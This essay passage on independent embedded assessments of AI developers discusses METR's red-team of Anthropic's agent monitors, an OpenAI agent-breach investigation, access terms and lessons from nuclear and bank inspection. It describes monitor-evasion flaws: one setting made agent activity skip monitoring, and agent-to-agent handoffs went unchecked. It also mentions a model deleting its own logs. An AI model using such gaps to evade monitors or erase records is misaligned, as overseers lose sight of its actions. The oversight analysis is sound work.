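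Employees can only report what they have noticed. In March 2026 METR sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to try to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, calls this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer, meaning a review by independent evaluators with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee.

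METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so the monitors skipped it. METR thought this flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The evaluator also found that the monitors were not checking the work that agents handed to other agents, a bug that Anthropic fixed within a day. As far as anyone has reported, no employee knew about either flaw, so a protected channel would not have revealed them.

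In the second embedded assessment, METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. They planned two days on site but spent six, because they needed to ask how OpenAI had put together the data and to request more. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. At ten seconds an entry, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read the board. The investigators gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the infrastructure.

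Evaluators who work on site can also talk to staff, who Charnock and colleagues expect may tell a visitor things they have not told management. The visitor can then compare what staff say with the official account. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking alignment researchers whether current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. An evaluator could ask more directly, "Which behaviours of this model can you not explain, and whom have you told?" Nobody would need to decide whether the answer amounted to a danger or a violation. Outsiders who can see original records can also find doubts that a summary left out, as METR did when it learned that one of Anthropic's 16 survey participants had never answered the survey question.

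Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Much will depend on whether the companies provide this access and on what the agreements allow evaluators to see and publish.

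### The terms of access

A company that invites an evaluator in can set conditions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, openly describes the conditions METR accepted. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact confidential information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

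Silent withdrawal can make an industry look safer than it is. If 30% of companies have a serious weakness and half of those withdraw when evaluators find it, only about 18% of the companies in the published results would have one, and readers could not tell that any had left.

METR also said that it depends on good relationships with companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor especially relevant, and it rarely contested redactions. Its position resembles that of the expert in Backus and Little's model, whose future work depends on the client's opinion. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since readers can take it into account.

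The companies, however, had no right to approve the joint report, and METR considered this an improvement on some earlier agreements. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports that spring, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it. An unused veto can still influence what a reviewer writes, because the reviewer knows about it from the start. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any confidential information beyond an agreed description of the work.

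Evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements too. Companies have good reason to require them, since a visitor may learn valuable secrets by accident. But SB 53 does not protect an evaluator whom a company drops for talking to the government. Someone from METR who came across an unexplained and frightening behaviour could be in a weaker legal position than a company employee who found the same thing. Charnock and colleagues recommend writing whistleblowing rights into the agreements. They also recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports every quarter, redact only sensitive information, and take serious unresolved concerns to the board. METR's public account of the Anthropic pilot describes no formal way to take a concern to the board if Anthropic had refused to fix something.

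### Inspectors who never leave

Other industries rely less on invitations. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The inspectors and examiners have a legal right to be there, so managers who dislike their findings cannot send them away.

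A permanent presence suits AI companies because they change their models and internal systems every few weeks, and an evaluator who leaves in March knows little about the systems in use by June. Permanent evaluators could also learn about an unexplained result before a release, when admitting that it isn't understood can still change the decision. But they might eventually become too friendly with the people they inspect, which is why the NRC rotates its inspectors and why senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

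Outside inspectors can see warning signs without recognizing their importance. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had known about signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognized their importance or fully passed them on. Evidently, an admission can also fail to reach the top of a regulator's own hierarchy. Bank examiners did notice problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

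Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements for their safety policies, according to Charnock and colleagues. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, as an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows, but the final act left them out. Because an audit tests whether a company kept its promises, a company that never promised to investigate unexplained behaviour could pass every year without investigating any.

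### Whether staff would write less down

The most serious objection to outside scrutiny is that staff will write fewer notes if they expect outsiders to read them. The company would then lose records that its own engineers need, and the outsiders would get too favorable a picture. Charnock and colleagues accept that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators cannot see them. A court can also demand what an assessor collects, which gives staff a practical reason to be careful. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

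Denmark's experience in the 1990s supports the objection. When outsiders gained access to incident reports, the number of reports halved within about a year. But the regulator, also an outsider, read the reports both before 1997 and after 2001, and staff reported readily once the law barred everyone else from seeing the reports and ruled out prosecution. Staff seem to have minded what might happen after somebody read a report more than they minded an outsider reading it.

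Even if staff record fewer unexplained results, the board may hear of more. Suppose engineers record 60 of every 100 unexplained results and managers pass on a third of those, so the board hears of 20. If evaluators arrive, engineers might record only 40, but if the evaluators reported three quarters of those, the board would hear of 30. The engineers' colleagues would still lose 20 records that might have helped them find a cause. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the real numbers, which nobody has measured.

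Evaluators at an AI company also don't depend entirely on what staff write. Computers automatically record most of what agents do, unless the model deletes the record, as in the log-file case. METR and Redwood Research could read the agents' messages regardless of what OpenAI's employees put in their notes. But these records show only what the agents did. If an engineer read them and could not explain them, evaluators can learn this only if she says so or writes it down. The objection is therefore strongest for admissions of not understanding, which evaluators most need to hear.

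AI companies could borrow only part of Denmark's solution. The Danish regulator publishes anonymous statistics and analysis but keeps the reports secret. Evaluators could treat interviews as confidential and publish totals, for example that staff described 14 behaviours they could not explain, 9 of which were still unexplained when the company released the model. This would give the public and the board a good deal of information without identifying anyone. However, no equivalent of Denmark's law shields the evaluators' notes from a court, and a contract with the company cannot provide that protection.
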